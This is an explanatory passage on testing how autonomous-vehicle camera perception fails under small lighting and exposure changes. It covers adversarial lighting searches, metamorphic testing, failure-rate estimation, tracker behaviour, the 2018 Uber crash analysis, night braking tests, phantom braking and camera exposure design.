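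It is uncertain how well these results apply to driving. The tests used computer-generated objects on a plain background, and the networks had to name one object instead of finding several in a street. The networks are also old. The team extended the camera search to ordinary photographs, using a model that generates new views, and found errors in ResNet18 and CLIP. However, they could not be sure that the new views resembled the training images, and the view generator could not change the lighting.

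### Gradients that reach the lamp

CMA-ES learns only from the network's outputs. A differentiable renderer also calculates how each pixel responds to a slight change in each light, which lets the search compute a damaging direction instead of guessing one. Liu, Tao and colleagues (2018), in *Beyond Pixel Norm-Balls*, built a renderer of this kind. (They are not the group behind the night-driving simulation ISETHDR.) Their method uses the chain rule:

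change in loss per unit of light = sum over pixels of (change in loss per unit of pixel value) × (change in pixel value per unit of light).

The search multiplies the logit's sensitivity to each pixel, computed from the network, by that pixel's sensitivity to the lighting, computed from the renderer. If dimming a headlamp darkens every pixel in a patch by 0.01, and the network's effective weights over that patch add up to 10, the logit falls by 0.1. The search does this calculation for every lighting parameter, adjusts the parameters slightly to lower the correct class's logit, and renders the scene again. It usually found an error in fewer than ten steps, which took a few seconds.

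Liu and his co-authors described the light arriving from all directions with 147 spherical harmonic coefficients, 49 for each of three colours. Spherical harmonics are smooth patterns on a sphere, analogous to the waves in a Fourier series. The team left out the finest patterns to exclude lighting too intricate to occur naturally. When each coefficient could change by at most 0.1, lighting found by search fooled the classifier more often than random lighting did. Errors also existed when only three parameters of natural skylight could vary, but they were harder to find. The CMA-Search team likewise reported that gradient descent struggled with few parameters, so an evolution strategy probably works better for a few lamps, and gradient descent for hundreds of coefficients.

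Liu and colleagues optimised lighting to cause errors in a ResNet. The same lighting caused errors in four other networks in 43.5% to 81.2% of cases, so it may also affect a car whose detector is unknown. Lighting optimised for a single viewpoint caused errors in 29.4% of unseen views, and lighting optimised for five viewpoints did so in 64.2%, so a lighting failure can persist as the camera moves.

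The renderer assumes matt surfaces, distant lights and light that bounces only once. A headlamp close to a wet road violates all three assumptions. Newer methods start from recorded streets. *InvRGB+L* (2025) recovers a scene's surfaces and lighting from camera and lidar data, and can then simulate the same scene at night with controllable streetlights and headlights. *SpectralSplat* (2026) also separates a street's appearance from its geometry, but leaves complex lighting from several sources to future work. Both methods could supply scenes for a failure search, although neither performs one.

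### Checking outputs without labels

A search can generate thousands of scenes, and for an end-to-end model nobody knows the correct steering angle in each. Metamorphic testing doesn't need the correct angle because it checks a relation between two of the model's outputs. If the sky dims by a tenth of a stop, the pedestrian's box should stay, and the steering angle should change by no more than a small tolerance. Some relations require the output to change, such as steering the other way when the image is mirrored. Like a flip rate, this check can't reveal that the model missed a pedestrian in both images.

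*DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) compared models with each other instead of checking one model against itself. It ran three variants of the steering network DAVE-2 on the same image and used gradients to find a change to the image that made them disagree. When they disagree, at least one is wrong, so the test needs no labels. For lighting, the tool could only brighten or darken every pixel by the same amount, and it used the average gradient to choose between the two. In one example, a model correctly turned left on the original image but turned right and crashed into the guardrail when the image was slightly darker.

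Starting from 2,000 images in each run, DeepXplore found between 1,720 and 1,930 images for each driving network that made the networks disagree. These counts give little evidence about changes as small as those from a passing van, because the tool's step size was 10 grey levels, more than twice the change that the van causes in a mid-grey pixel. The method also cannot detect a mistake that all three networks make, and they may share mistakes because they are variants of one design trained on the same data.

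In *DeepTest*, Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017) generated altered driving images and checked the steering angles using metamorphic relations, which specify how the outputs for the original and altered images should relate. The tool also tried to activate as many of a network's neurons as possible, much as a software test might try to run every line of a program. In *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) object to such coverage targets in general because a record of what the tests have exercised doesn't translate into an estimate of the remaining risk.

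More recent tools automatically choose metamorphic relations and create scenes. *AutoMT* (2025) uses several language-model agents for metamorphic testing, and *A Digital Twin Framework for Metamorphic Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) combines a virtual copy of the driving environment with a generative model.

### Searches from 2025 and 2026

Generative models can also search for failures. Zarei, Jutras and colleagues (2025), in *AUTHENTICATION*, kept a car's pixels fixed and had an image generator replace everything around it, using prompts such as night, fog or glaring sun. At each step, they used the gradient of a detector's loss to push the image towards one where the detector missed or misclassified the car. They report failures in 6.58% of generated images, which would match five failures among the 76 car images they analysed. If that is the sample, the true rate could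 be anywhere from about 2% to 15%. Average structural similarity to the original was only 0.23, where 1 means identical, and some images had uneven road markings or unnatural objects. The method is useful for finding difficult surroundings, but it doesn't measure sensitivity to small changes.

Other searches add errors to the perception model's output instead of changing the image. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) samples sequences of errors in another vehicle's observed position and speed that make a simulated car fail at a four-way junction. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) searches for failures in a commercial truck planner during a highway cut-in by adding noise to the perceived position of the nearest vehicle. The noise has a standard deviation along the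 road of 1 metre plus 2% of the distance.

The truck never collided in 2,000 runs with random noise, so the collision rate under that noise is below about 0.15% with 95% confidence. Adaptive stress testing, which uses reinforcement learning to choose the noise, caused collisions in 94.6% of 300 runs. A diffusion model trained repeatedly on the most dangerous sequences caused collisions in about 3% of runs.

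Adaptive stress testing had the higher figure, but its noise sequences were far less probable and tended to repeat one pattern, a problem known as mode collapse. The diffusion model found more varied failures, with probabilities similar to those of random noise, so adaptive stress testing isn't necessarily the better method for judging risk. Warner and colleagues classed four of the diffusion model's nine collisions as physically unavoidable by the time the truck could have braked, and the other five as planner failures. They also grouped 300 of the reinforcement-learning failures by their main patterns of variation and found three types, with the most influential errors occurring just before impact. Grouping matters in any search because collisions with the same cause should count as one finding.

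Passing tests can also be useful starting points for finding failures. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) looks for near-misses in simulations that ended safely and makes minimal changes around those moments. Many of the near-misses then turn into failures.

### Whether a rare failure matters

Rare failures deserve attention because a large fleet can still encounter them often. If 100,000 cars each pass 100 pedestrians a day, the fleet has 10 million encounters daily, and a failure that affects one encounter in 10 million occurs about once a day. Conditions that look contrived in a test may also be common on the road. Police cars and ambulances use emergency lights every day, but when Feldman and colleagues reported their results on these lights, Tesla answered that adversarial changes to the environment were outside the scope of its bug bounty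 programme.

One argument against this search is that finding a failure does not show how often it occurs or how long it lasts. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM systems in which more than 60% of software faults were "5,000-year bugs", each causing a failure about once in 5,000 years of operation. Fixing many of those can improve safety less than fixing one common fault. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025) found visibly more accidents in its model when the chance of overlooking a hazard was 1 in 1,000 than when it was 1 in 10,000.

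As a hypothetical example, if one of these daily misses in ten lasts too long for the tracker to compensate, and one encounter in 1,000 requires the car to brake, the dangerous combination occurs once in 10,000 days, or about 27 years, across the whole fleet. A failure region 1,000 times larger would produce it every ten days. The search could return the same result in both cases, a single miss found after a small lighting change. The calculation may be too optimistic because it assumes that the three factors are independent, and the van that shortens the exposure may also hide the pedestrian until she steps out.

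The risk from a failure depends on how often it occurs and how long it lasts, so when a search finds one, the region of conditions that causes it has to be measured before drawing any conclusion about safety. But there can be many rare regions. If 10,000 separate regions each affect one encounter in 10 million, together they affect one in 1,000, and fixing them one by one would be hopeless. Random tests can reveal that total even when they have almost no chance of hitting a particular region, so they are still needed alongside a search.

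Zhao's group compare random driving with a plan that divides its tests equally among scene types. Which method finds a fault sooner depends on which scenes the fault affects. With 10,000 tests, random driving has about a 10% chance of finding a fault that affects 1 in 100,000 ordinary scenes. If there are 100 scene types and the fault is confined to one that makes up 0.1% of driving, where 1% of scenes fail, the equal plan has a 63% chance of finding it. If that type instead makes up 10% of driving and 1 in 10,000 of its scenes fail, the equal plan's chance is 1%.

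### Estimating a failure region's share

The model's failure rate in ordinary conditions is the sum, over all types of condition, of how often each type occurs multiplied by how often the model fails in it. An engineer can therefore measure these two factors separately for a type of condition that a search has found.

Suppose the search finds that the detector misses pedestrians when the brightness of the sky, headlamps and shop window falls within certain limits. The engineer checks the fleet's logs and finds that 30 of 60,000 pedestrian encounters, or 0.05%, fall within those limits. The engineer then renders 500 scenes within the limits, sampling settings at the frequencies found in the logs, and the detector misses the pedestrian in 120 of them, or 24%. Misses within these limits would therefore occur in about 0.05% × 24% = 0.012% of all pedestrian encounters, or one in 8,300. Random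 sampling would need about a million renderings to find 120 such misses.

Most of the uncertainty comes from the 30 logged encounters. A count of 30 is consistent with a true average of about 20 to 43, so the share could be from 0.008% to 0.017%, and more rendering would barely narrow that range. The logs also have to include encounters in which the detector missed the pedestrian, or they will undercount the conditions in question.

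If the search draws its settings from a known distribution, the engineer can use importance sampling to estimate the share of failures on the road. Each failure is weighted by how common its setting is on the road divided by how often the search tries it, so a failure at a setting tried 1,000 times as often as it occurs on the road counts as a thousandth. The estimate is the average over all tests, with passes counted as zero. It is usually too low if the search produces only one pattern of settings and misses the others.

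Errors in the simulator carry over into all these estimates. Zhao's group suggest comparing failure rates from a limited set of real tests with rates from simulation. In their example, 17 of 500 real scenes (3.4%) and 45 of 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%) end in a near-miss. They want 95% confidence that the two rates are within two percentage points of each other, but these data give only about 83%, so the simulator fails the check. For a region with a share of 0.012%, a two-point tolerance would be useless, and 500 random real scenes would probably contain no failures. The comparison has to be made inside the region, for instance with a dummy at the kerb and the lamps set to the values the search found.

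## Tracing a perception error to braking and steering

Suppose a search has found lighting in which the detector loses the pedestrian at the kerb for 0.4 seconds. At 50 km/h, the car travels 5.6 metres in that time. If the gap begins when the car is 60 metres away from her, the car still has plenty of room to stop when the detector finds her again. If it begins at 30 metres and she steps out, the car will probably hit her. The result depends on when the gap occurs, how long it lasts, whether the object is in the car's path, and how the planner responds.

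### From a late detection to an impact speed

Vassilev and colleagues at NIST calculate the distance a car needs to stop, in metres, as

s × r ÷ 3.6 + s² ÷ (250 × f),

where s is the speed in km/h, r the reaction time in seconds and f the friction coefficient between tyres and road. The first term is the distance the car covers before it brakes, and the second is the braking distance. At 50 km/h, with a reaction time of 1 second and f = 0.75 for dry asphalt, the car needs 13.9 + 13.3 = 27.2 metres. On wet asphalt with f = 0.25, it needs 53.9 metres.

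The paper describes this as a comfortable stop, but on dry asphalt the formula implies a steady deceleration of 7.2 m/s², which most passengers would consider emergency braking. At a gentler 3 m/s², the car needs 46 metres to stop, so a planner that brakes smoothly depends on detections from much further away.

In the 30-metre case, the box returns when the pedestrian is 24.4 metres away, which is 2.8 metres too late to stop on the dry road. A car that starts to react x metres too late and then brakes at deceleration a reaches her at a speed of √(2ax). For 2.8 metres, that is 23 km/h. Reacting even one metre too late gives 14 km/h, because a braking car loses much of its speed in the last few metres.

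Many missed objects need no response at all. As Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, point out, standard detection scores penalise missing a parked car 50 metres away in the next lane as much as missing a vehicle 10 metres ahead on a collision course. They instead calculate how hard the car would have to brake for each missed object. For an object at constant speed, the required deceleration is

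(Δv)² ÷ [2 × (R − Δv × t)],

where Δv is the closing speed, R the distance and t the reaction time, which they set at 0.3 seconds. A car approaching a standing pedestrian at 50 km/h would have to brake at 3.7 m/s² from 30 metres, 6.1 from 20 metres and 8.9 from 15 metres.

The score for a miss is the highest deceleration required while the miss lasts. In one recorded drive, a detector failed to report a vehicle in the car's own lane for about 16 seconds, but the score was only 2.4 m/s² because both vehicles were slowing to a stop. Across two data sets, between 65% and 93% of errors fell below the thresholds that Kaul and colleagues chose for a critical error. The percentage depends on those thresholds, and Kaul and colleagues recommend using the scores to sort errors, not to prove safety.

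A late detection raises the demand on steering faster than the demand on braking. Moving sideways by y metres in T seconds requires a lateral acceleration of 2y ÷ T². A car 1.8 metres wide must move 1.65 metres sideways to pass a person 0.5 metres wide directly ahead with half a metre to spare. With 1.5 seconds left, that requires 1.5 m/s². A 0.4-second gap in detection leaves 1.1 seconds and raises the required acceleration to 2.7 m/s².

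Misjudging the lane can also cause steering errors, even if the model detects every object. Suppose a lighting change biases the lane estimate so that the car accelerates sideways by an unwanted 0.1 m/s² for three seconds. If nothing corrects it, the car ends up 45 cm off its line. At 30 frames per second, random errors of the same typical size that change with each frame would mostly cancel, leaving the car about 5 cm off. This fits the simulator tests by Lambertenghi and colleagues, in which shot noise made the car drift more but caused no run to fail.

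### Which misses a tracker absorbs

A tracker might bridge up to two consecutive misses by predicting the object's position from its last estimated velocity, and require three detections before reporting a new object. A two-frame gap in detections then has no effect on the planner. With a 12-frame gap, the tracker deletes the pedestrian at the third miss and reports her again at the third detection after the gap. She is still absent from its output for 12 frames, starting two frames later than the gap in detections.

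The new track also starts with a poor estimate of her motion. If the typical error in each box position is 10 cm, the typical error in a velocity calculated from three frames at 30 frames per second is about 2 m/s, which is faster than she walks. With 12 frames, the error falls to about 0.25 m/s.

Tolerating more missed detections helps, but the tracker's predictions contain no new information. If the pedestrian is standing still when detections stop and then steps into the road, the tracker still places her at the kerb until the detector finds her again. With a longer tolerance, the tracker also keeps tracking false objects for longer.

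Engineers sometimes justify a tracker's settings by multiplying miss rates, which is valid only for independent misses and not for those caused by a lasting exposure shift. Suppose the overall miss rate is 4%, but after one miss the chance of another is 90%. The chance that three particular frames all fail is then

0.04 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 3.2%,

about 500 times the figure for independent misses. The average gap lasts ten frames, and almost a third of gaps last at least 12 frames, or 0.4 seconds. A ten-second recording has roughly a 30% chance of containing one that long. Under independence the chance would be practically zero, although the average miss rate is identical.

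A faster camera has the same limitation. Doubling the frame rate gives the detector six frames in a tenth of a second instead of three, which makes it far less likely to miss an object in every frame if noise is the cause. But an exposure shift that lasts half a second affects all six frames, so the detector will probably miss the object in all of them.

A useful check is to measure what share of misses are followed by another miss. If that share is close to the overall miss rate, multiplying is reasonable. If it is much higher, the safety calculation needs measured gap lengths or a model in which perception errors depend on earlier ones. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2025) cites hidden Markov models and recurrent neural networks that learn this dependence from production data.

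Emergency braking often has a stricter filter than the tracker because an unnecessary hard stop is dangerous. *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026) describes a last-resort braking system that waits for several consecutive scans before braking. In simulated crossings, it braked unnecessarily in 1.12% of cases (799 of 71,497). But it braked in only 76% of the crossings where timely braking could have prevented a collision (26,276 of 34,663).

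Flicker can defeat this kind of filter. If the detector finds a pedestrian only in every second frame, it never produces three detections in a row, so a brake that needs three would never act, even with a detection rate of 50%. In simulation, the same brake missed only 75 of 140,292 avoidable conflicts with a braking vehicle ahead, but the simulation used a stable track throughout and so did not include flicker.

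### The NIST stop-sign tests

Vassilev's group connected detection scores to stopping distance. In the CARLA driving simulator, a car approached a stop sign at a constant 30 mph while five detectors (YOLOv8, YOLOv9, DETR50, DETR101 and RT-DETR) processed its camera images. The researchers averaged the five confidence scores at each distance. To pass, the average had to reach 0.75 before the car was 25.55 metres from the sign and not drop below 0.75 after that. The 25.55 metres was their stopping distance for a dry road.

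The first set of tests had 972 scenarios, which combined three levels each of cloud, rain, fog, sun height and sun direction with four degrees of obstruction. A second set of 1,056 added harsher weather and more obstructions, including trees, graffiti and altered signs. Fog and a low sun did the most harm among the weather settings. The researchers chose the handful of failures they discuss in detail to illustrate the problem, so these cases cannot be used to estimate a failure rate.

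In experiment 117, the weather was clear and a parked ambulance partly hid the sign. The average score was close to zero at the stopping distance and exceeded 0.75 only within 13.55 metres of the sign. That is 12 metres late, or 0.9 seconds at 30 mph. The car travels 13.4 metres during a one-second reaction, which leaves 0.14 metres for braking. (The formula gives a stopping distance of 25.85 metres, while the tests used 25.55. Starting from the lower figure leaves 0.44 metres.) Braking to a stop takes 12.4 metres, so the car would pass the sign at nearly 30 mph. With a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, it would still pass at about 14 mph.

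This calculation assumes that the planner waits for an average of 0.75, which is demanding because if one detector misses the sign, the other four have to average 0.94. The detectors disagreed widely between 25 and 10 metres, so some probably found the sign earlier than the average suggests, and a car using one of those might have braked sooner.

Experiment 325 took place on a rainy night, again with the ambulance in the way. The average score rose to about 0.68 at 16.55 metres, fell to 0.55 at 13.55 metres, and reached 0.75 at about 12.55 metres. The researchers worry that a planner could stop braking during such a dip. A single detector can cause a dip of this size. If its score falls from 0.65 to below the detection threshold of 0.20, it counts as zero, and the five-detector average drops by 0.13. But the car was already well inside its stopping distance, so even a steady score of 0.68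 would have failed the test.

Most of the distances quoted in the study are 3 metres apart. If the scores were sampled at that spacing, they are 0.22 seconds apart, or six to seven frames at 30 frames per second, and flicker between samples would not appear in the curves.

Two runs with a real car showed similar behaviour. A person stood in front of the sign, and a human drove. On the 10 mph approach, the average stayed high from 28 to 12 metres, fell from about 0.85 to 0.15 at 10 metres, and recovered at 7 metres. The driver was slowing towards 5 mph, so the dip lasted roughly a second. It ended just before the 6-metre stopping distance, so the car could still have stopped in time if the planner ignored the dip. At 25 mph, the average was near zero at the 19-metre stopping distance and did not pass 0.75 until about 13 metres. After a one-second reaction, the car would have had less than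 2 of the 8.6 metres it needs to brake.

These results are weaker evidence about small lighting changes than the word "sensitivity" in the title suggests. In the first set, the sun moved in steps of 33 degrees, and rain and fog changed by a third of the simulator's full range. Every failure described in detail also involves an obstruction or an altered sign. The detectors were general-purpose models trained on everyday photographs rather than driving data, and CARLA's weather and images are not photorealistic.

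The researchers' examples do not establish their conclusion that even small changes in sun height can have a profound effect. With an altered sign in clear weather, the average score at the stopping distance was about 0.40 both when the sun was 75 degrees above the horizon and when it was 10 degrees below it. The scores differed at other distances, but an 85-degree difference in sun height isn't a small change.

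Disagreement between models is also an imperfect substitute for sensitivity. In the 25 mph run, all five detectors missed the sign at the stopping distance, so their disagreement was close to zero where the test failed. The researchers therefore treat a low average with low disagreement as a warning sign. But the models can also disagree about an image even when each model's output stays steady as the exposure changes.

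### How changes of class erased a pedestrian's motion

A model can detect a pedestrian in nearly every frame and still give the planner a wrong path for her if the software discards her past motion whenever it reclassifies her. This happened before a fatal crash on 18 March 2018, when an Uber test car hit a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board published the car's log in its investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

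| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Static |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between static and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Static, partly in the car's lane |
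| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Each time the software changed her classification, it ignored her earlier positions when predicting her path. It couldn't calculate her velocity from a single position, so it usually predicted that she would stay where she was. When a classification lasted long enough to build up some history, the software combined that history with a typical goal for the class, such as following the lane. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and its design did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. In 2.5 seconds, a person walking at 1.4 m/s covers 3.5 metres, about the width of a lane, so a static prediction that far ahead can place her in the wrong lane.

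The NIST formula gives a stopping distance of about 47 metres at this speed. Based on the logged speeds, the car was roughly 48 metres from the point of impact 2.5 seconds beforehand, when the software still predicted that a bicycle would continue along the next lane. The software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, at about 22 metres. Stopping in that distance would have required a deceleration of about 8.4 m/s², more than the 7 m/s² that Uber allowed. The software then suppressed braking for one second, a delay Uber had added because it was concerned about false alarms. The car covered another 19 metres during that delay and hit the woman at 39 mph.

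The NTSB gives the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road because of her phone, and lists Uber's inadequate safety procedures among the contributing factors. The classes in the log came from radar and lidar, not from the cameras, so the crash is not evidence of sensitivity to lighting. It is relevant here because the tracker discarded an object's motion history when its class changed. If a camera model scores someone 0.41 as a pedestrian and 0.40 as a cyclist, a small exposure change could reverse the ranking, and a tracker with this design would discard the person's motion history each time.

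Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changes. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the company ran the crash data through a revised version, which recognised the pedestrian 88 metres away, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and started braking more than 4 seconds before that impact. Uber ran this test itself. The revised version also included other changes, so the improvement can't be attributed to keeping earlier positions alone.

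### Reflective clothing on the test track

Track tests measure the behavior of the whole car, including its sensors, filters and brakes. In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2024) tested three 2023 models at night for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body. Each car approached a crossing pedestrian dummy at 25 mph, either without road lighting or with lighting that averaged 10 or 20 lux. The Honda CR-V hit the dummy in 84% of trials, the Mazda CX-5 in 88% and the Subaru Forester in 2%.

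IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) includes the average speed reduction for each outfit. The table gives the figures for the Honda and the Mazda with low beams.

| Clothing | CR-V at 0, 10 and 20 lux | CX-5 at 0, 10 and 20 lux |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 0%, 9%, 39% | 30%, 31%, 84% |
| White | 0%, 95%, 62% | 38%, 33%, 32% |
| Reflective jacket | 0%, 0%, 0% | 53%, 58%, 62% |
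| Reflective strips on limbs and joints | 0%, 0%, 0% | 0%, 0%, 0% |

Reflective strips help human drivers recognise a moving person, but with the strips, neither car slowed under any lighting. The Forester stopped in every trial except one, with the strips at 10 lux, in which it still lost more than 80% of its speed. The failures are therefore avoidable in these conditions, although the cars' different sensors may account for some of the gap in performance.

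With the dummy in white, the CR-V slowed from 25 mph to about 1 mph at 10 lux, a 95% reduction, but only to 9.5 mph at a brighter 20 lux, a 62% reduction. A lack of light cannot explain that difference, but chance might. A single collision is 2% of the Forester's trials, which implies 40 to 66 trials per car, or roughly three to five per condition. With so few runs, one complete failure to brake could lower the average by 20 to 33 percentage points.

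Kidd and Spivey suggest that the hardware may be insufficient or the algorithms "too brittle" for the way pedestrians' appearance varies at night. The track results can't distinguish between these explanations because the testers recorded the cars' speed but not the detectors' scores. The changes tested were also large, since doubling the road lighting is about one stop and new clothing changes much of the pedestrian's image. Repeating the white-clothing test at 10, 11 and 12 lux, with many runs at each, would test sensitivity to small lighting changes much better.

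### Phantom braking

A small image change can also make the model detect an object that isn't there, and the car may brake for it. This is called phantom braking, a term that also covers braking for real objects that pose no danger. The main risk is a rear-end collision.

Very short false detections can trigger emergency braking. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) inserted false obstacles into simulated motorway driving and recorded emergency braking in 41.8% of runs. In 72.6% of those cases, the obstacle lasted less than 0.3 seconds. The car hit nothing, but the time gap between vehicles fell below 1.2 seconds after 38.7% of the false stops.

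Requiring an object to persist for 0.3 seconds would have prevented most of these stops, but it would also delay every correct reaction by up to 0.3 seconds. At 50 km/h, a car travels 4.2 metres in that time, so one that would have stopped just short of a pedestrian would instead hit them at 28 km/h. A more stable detector reduces both unnecessary stops and late reactions, whereas changing the delay reduces one and increases the other.

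Distance errors involve a similar tradeoff. In the same simulations, overestimating an obstacle's distance by 20% delayed braking by an average of 0.5 seconds. Underestimating distance made emergency braking 46.2% more frequent and lowered average speed by 8.1% in stop-and-go traffic. If a system judges distance from the size of an object's bounding box, a lighting change that alters the box's size could cause either error.

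Kaul and colleagues score a false object by multiplying the average deceleration it would require by how long it lasts. In one recorded drive, a tracker reported a phantom 20 to 25 metres ahead for about 19 seconds while the car travelled at roughly 8 m/s. The required deceleration never exceeded 1.6 m/s², too little to look alarming in any single frame, but the score came to 7.2 m/s, nearly the car's entire speed. The score measures the phantom's potential effect, because the recorded car never responded to it. A car that slowed down would soon have needed less braking.

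### Tests in which the car reacts

In a closed-loop test, the planner responds to the perception model's output, and its response changes what the sensors record next. A missed pedestrian may be harmless because the car was already slowing, or a brief false detection may cause a crash that no detection score predicts.

Nascimento and colleagues ran 18,356 simulations of cars crossing a junction without traffic lights, 9,661 of them with errors added to the perception output. Missed objects, blind regions, errors in angle, delays and phantom obstacles all significantly raised the odds of a collision. Drift in the perceived position along a straight line reduced the distance to other vehicles but did not significantly raise the odds of a collision. In the motorway simulations, by contrast, phantom obstacles led to no collisions. The difference may be because a car that stops for a phantom obstacle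 in a junction can stay in the path of crossing traffic.

*Check Your Blind Spots* (2026) compares complete perception systems by their effect on braking. Its method places hypothetical objects in the planner's view to find where running the detector matters most. The test used 155 CARLA routes that require braking, each with three random variations of traffic, and counted each system's missed required braking, unnecessary hard braking and preventable collisions. The proposed method caused significantly less unnecessary hard braking than every alternative, but only two alternatives missed significantly more required braking. A separate program steered the car without reacting to other road users, so the results concern only braking.

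Replaying recorded drives takes fewer resources than a full simulation and uses real sensor data. In *Scaling Learning-based AEB with Massive Unlabeled Data* (2026), the simulated car follows the recording until its emergency brake triggers, then slows according to a braking model. Other vehicles continue as recorded. This is enough to calculate how much speed the brake removes before a crash, but not to judge phantom braking, because the driver behind cannot respond.

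The developers then ran the system in cars for 10 million km without letting it operate the brakes, and experts reviewed every time it would have braked. This can reveal false alarms at no risk to anyone. It is much less useful for finding missed pedestrians, because there is no braking decision to review when the system fails to react.

None of these closed-loop tests changed the exposure by a tenth of a stop, and Nascimento's group deliberately left sensor noise out. An engineer can measure the effects of such changes in two steps. The engineer first varies exposure and noise over recorded approaches and logs when each pedestrian disappears from the detections, for how long, and how the detected position and class change. The engineer then adds those same errors, with their original timing, to the perception output in a closed-loop simulation and compares each run with an identical one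 without errors. For the pedestrian at dusk, the comparison shows how much the van's tenth-of-a-stop exposure change alters braking distance and impact speed. Drawing the errors at random from an average miss rate would break up the long detection gaps and make the van's effect look almost harmless.

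## Reducing sensitivity in the camera, the model and the sensor set

When the white van makes the detector miss the pedestrian, the camera shortens its exposure, the network gives the pedestrian a lower score in the darker image, the score falls below the detection threshold, and no other sensor detects the pedestrian. Engineers can intervene at any of these points. Most published gains were measured on changes much larger than the van's tenth of a stop, so they need careful interpretation.

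### Exposure control trained with the detector

Many cameras set exposure to bring the mean pixel value close to a target, so a bright van makes everything else in the frame darker. Onzon, Mannan and Heide (2021), in *Neural Auto-Exposure for High-Dynamic Range Object Detection*, replaced this rule with a small network trained together with the detector. The network receives 59 brightness histograms from the whole frame and parts of it, along with features that the detector has already computed. It can raise or lower the exposure by up to a factor of ten. It is trained on the detector's loss on the next frame, so it learns to choose exposures at which the detector works well.

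To test it, they simulated a first frame with the wrong exposure, had each method correct the exposure, and measured average precision on the second frame. Average precision is a detection score from 0 to 100 that reflects both misses and false alarms.

| Initial exposure error | Mean-brightness rule | Rule based on image gradients | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times (0.6 stops) | 30.9 | 31.7 | 34.0 |
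| 4 times (2 stops) | 30.0 | 28.9 | 34.1 |
| 10 times (3.3 stops) | 26.8 | 22.9 | 33.4 |

The often-quoted gain of more than 6 points is for tenfold errors. For the smallest error, the network leads the better rule by 2.3 points. The network's score varies by less than a point across the three rows, while the mean-brightness rule's score drops by four. In a daytime road test with two cameras side by side and several tunnels on the route, the network scored 32.4 and the mean-brightness rule 28.8.

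Retraining the detector helped more than the new exposure network did. With the mean-brightness rule and the smallest error, a detector trained on ordinary images scored 18.9. Fine-tuning it on driving images that simulated the target camera raised the score to 31.1. Some of that 12-point gain probably comes from training on more scenes like the test scenes, but matching the training images to the camera is still the sensible first step.

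On the road, the system applies only a tenth of each change the network outputs, measured in stops. If the network outputs a cut of a tenth of a stop because of the van, the next frame darkens by a hundredth of a stop. This slows recovery from large errors. At 30 frames per second, a one-stop error takes 22 frames, or 0.7 seconds, to shrink below a tenth of a stop. Another risk is feedback, because each exposure affects the features that determine the next one. If the exposure drifts up and down under steady light, the feedback loop is unstable.

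In *JOCA*, Yan, Bryson and Dansereau (2025) also optimised the hardware, using a genetic algorithm to choose the camera's position, lens and sensor while the exposure network and detector trained. In the CARLA simulator, their system's average precision was 32.5 under normal noise, compared with 31.8 for the best alternative. It was 28.9 compared with 27.6 at 20 times the noise, and 30.3 compared with 27.1 at four times the motion blur.

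Their comparison cameras show that testing only under normal noise can favour the camera that is more sensitive to noise. The camera with 1.55-micrometre pixels scored 31.8 under normal noise but 23.4 at 20 times the noise, while the one with 3.75-micrometre pixels scored 28.9 and 27.6. Each larger pixel collects almost six times as much light, but the camera has far fewer of them, so distant objects have less detail.

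### High dynamic range and flickering lamps

A camera with a wide enough dynamic range can record both the van and the dark coat at one exposure setting, so it doesn't have to change exposure when the van appears. Engineers measure this range in decibels, and one stop is about 6 dB. *Neural Exposure Fusion for High-Dynamic Range Object Detection* (Onzon, Bömer and colleagues, 2024) gives 60 to 70 dB for a conventional single capture and 120 to 140 dB for current high-dynamic-range car sensors. A tunnel exit can reach 180 dB, so these sensors still lose information there.

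The image can vary even when the exposure is constant. The image signal processor has to compress the wide brightness range, and if it adapts its tone curve to each frame, the van can still make the pedestrian darker in the image. Engineers should fix the tone curve or test it along with the exposure.

Conventional processors merge several captures into one image before detection. The 2024 method instead extracts features from each capture and merges those, with a learned weight for each exposure at each place in the image. It gives the most weight to the short exposure outside a tunnel and to the longer ones inside. It scored 2.7 points higher than a detector that used conventionally merged raw images. The drawback is that the first part of the network has to process every capture.

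A wide dynamic range helps less when a single exposure can cover the scene. In the simulations of *Soft Prototyping Camera Designs for Car Detection* (2019), average car detection was about as good with the best single exposure as with several merged exposures, at light levels from 10 to 500 lux. The brightest parts of those images were typically about 500 times as bright as the darkest (54 dB), which one exposure can capture. Headlamps at dusk or a tunnel exit would be a better test of merged exposures.

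Merging captures can make moving objects appear doubled, because the captures cover different moments, and splitting pixels in two leaves less room for resolution. In *High Dynamic Range Modulo Imaging for Robust Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Contreras, Monroy and Bacca (2025) avoid multiple captures by using a modulo sensor, in which a pixel resets to zero when it is full. They found that a YOLOv10 detector performed about as well with modulo imaging as with high-dynamic-range images, and much better than with saturated ones. However, when a pixel is almost full, a tiny increase in light sends its recorded value from maximum to zero, so any error in undoing the reset could appear or vanish with a small change in exposure.

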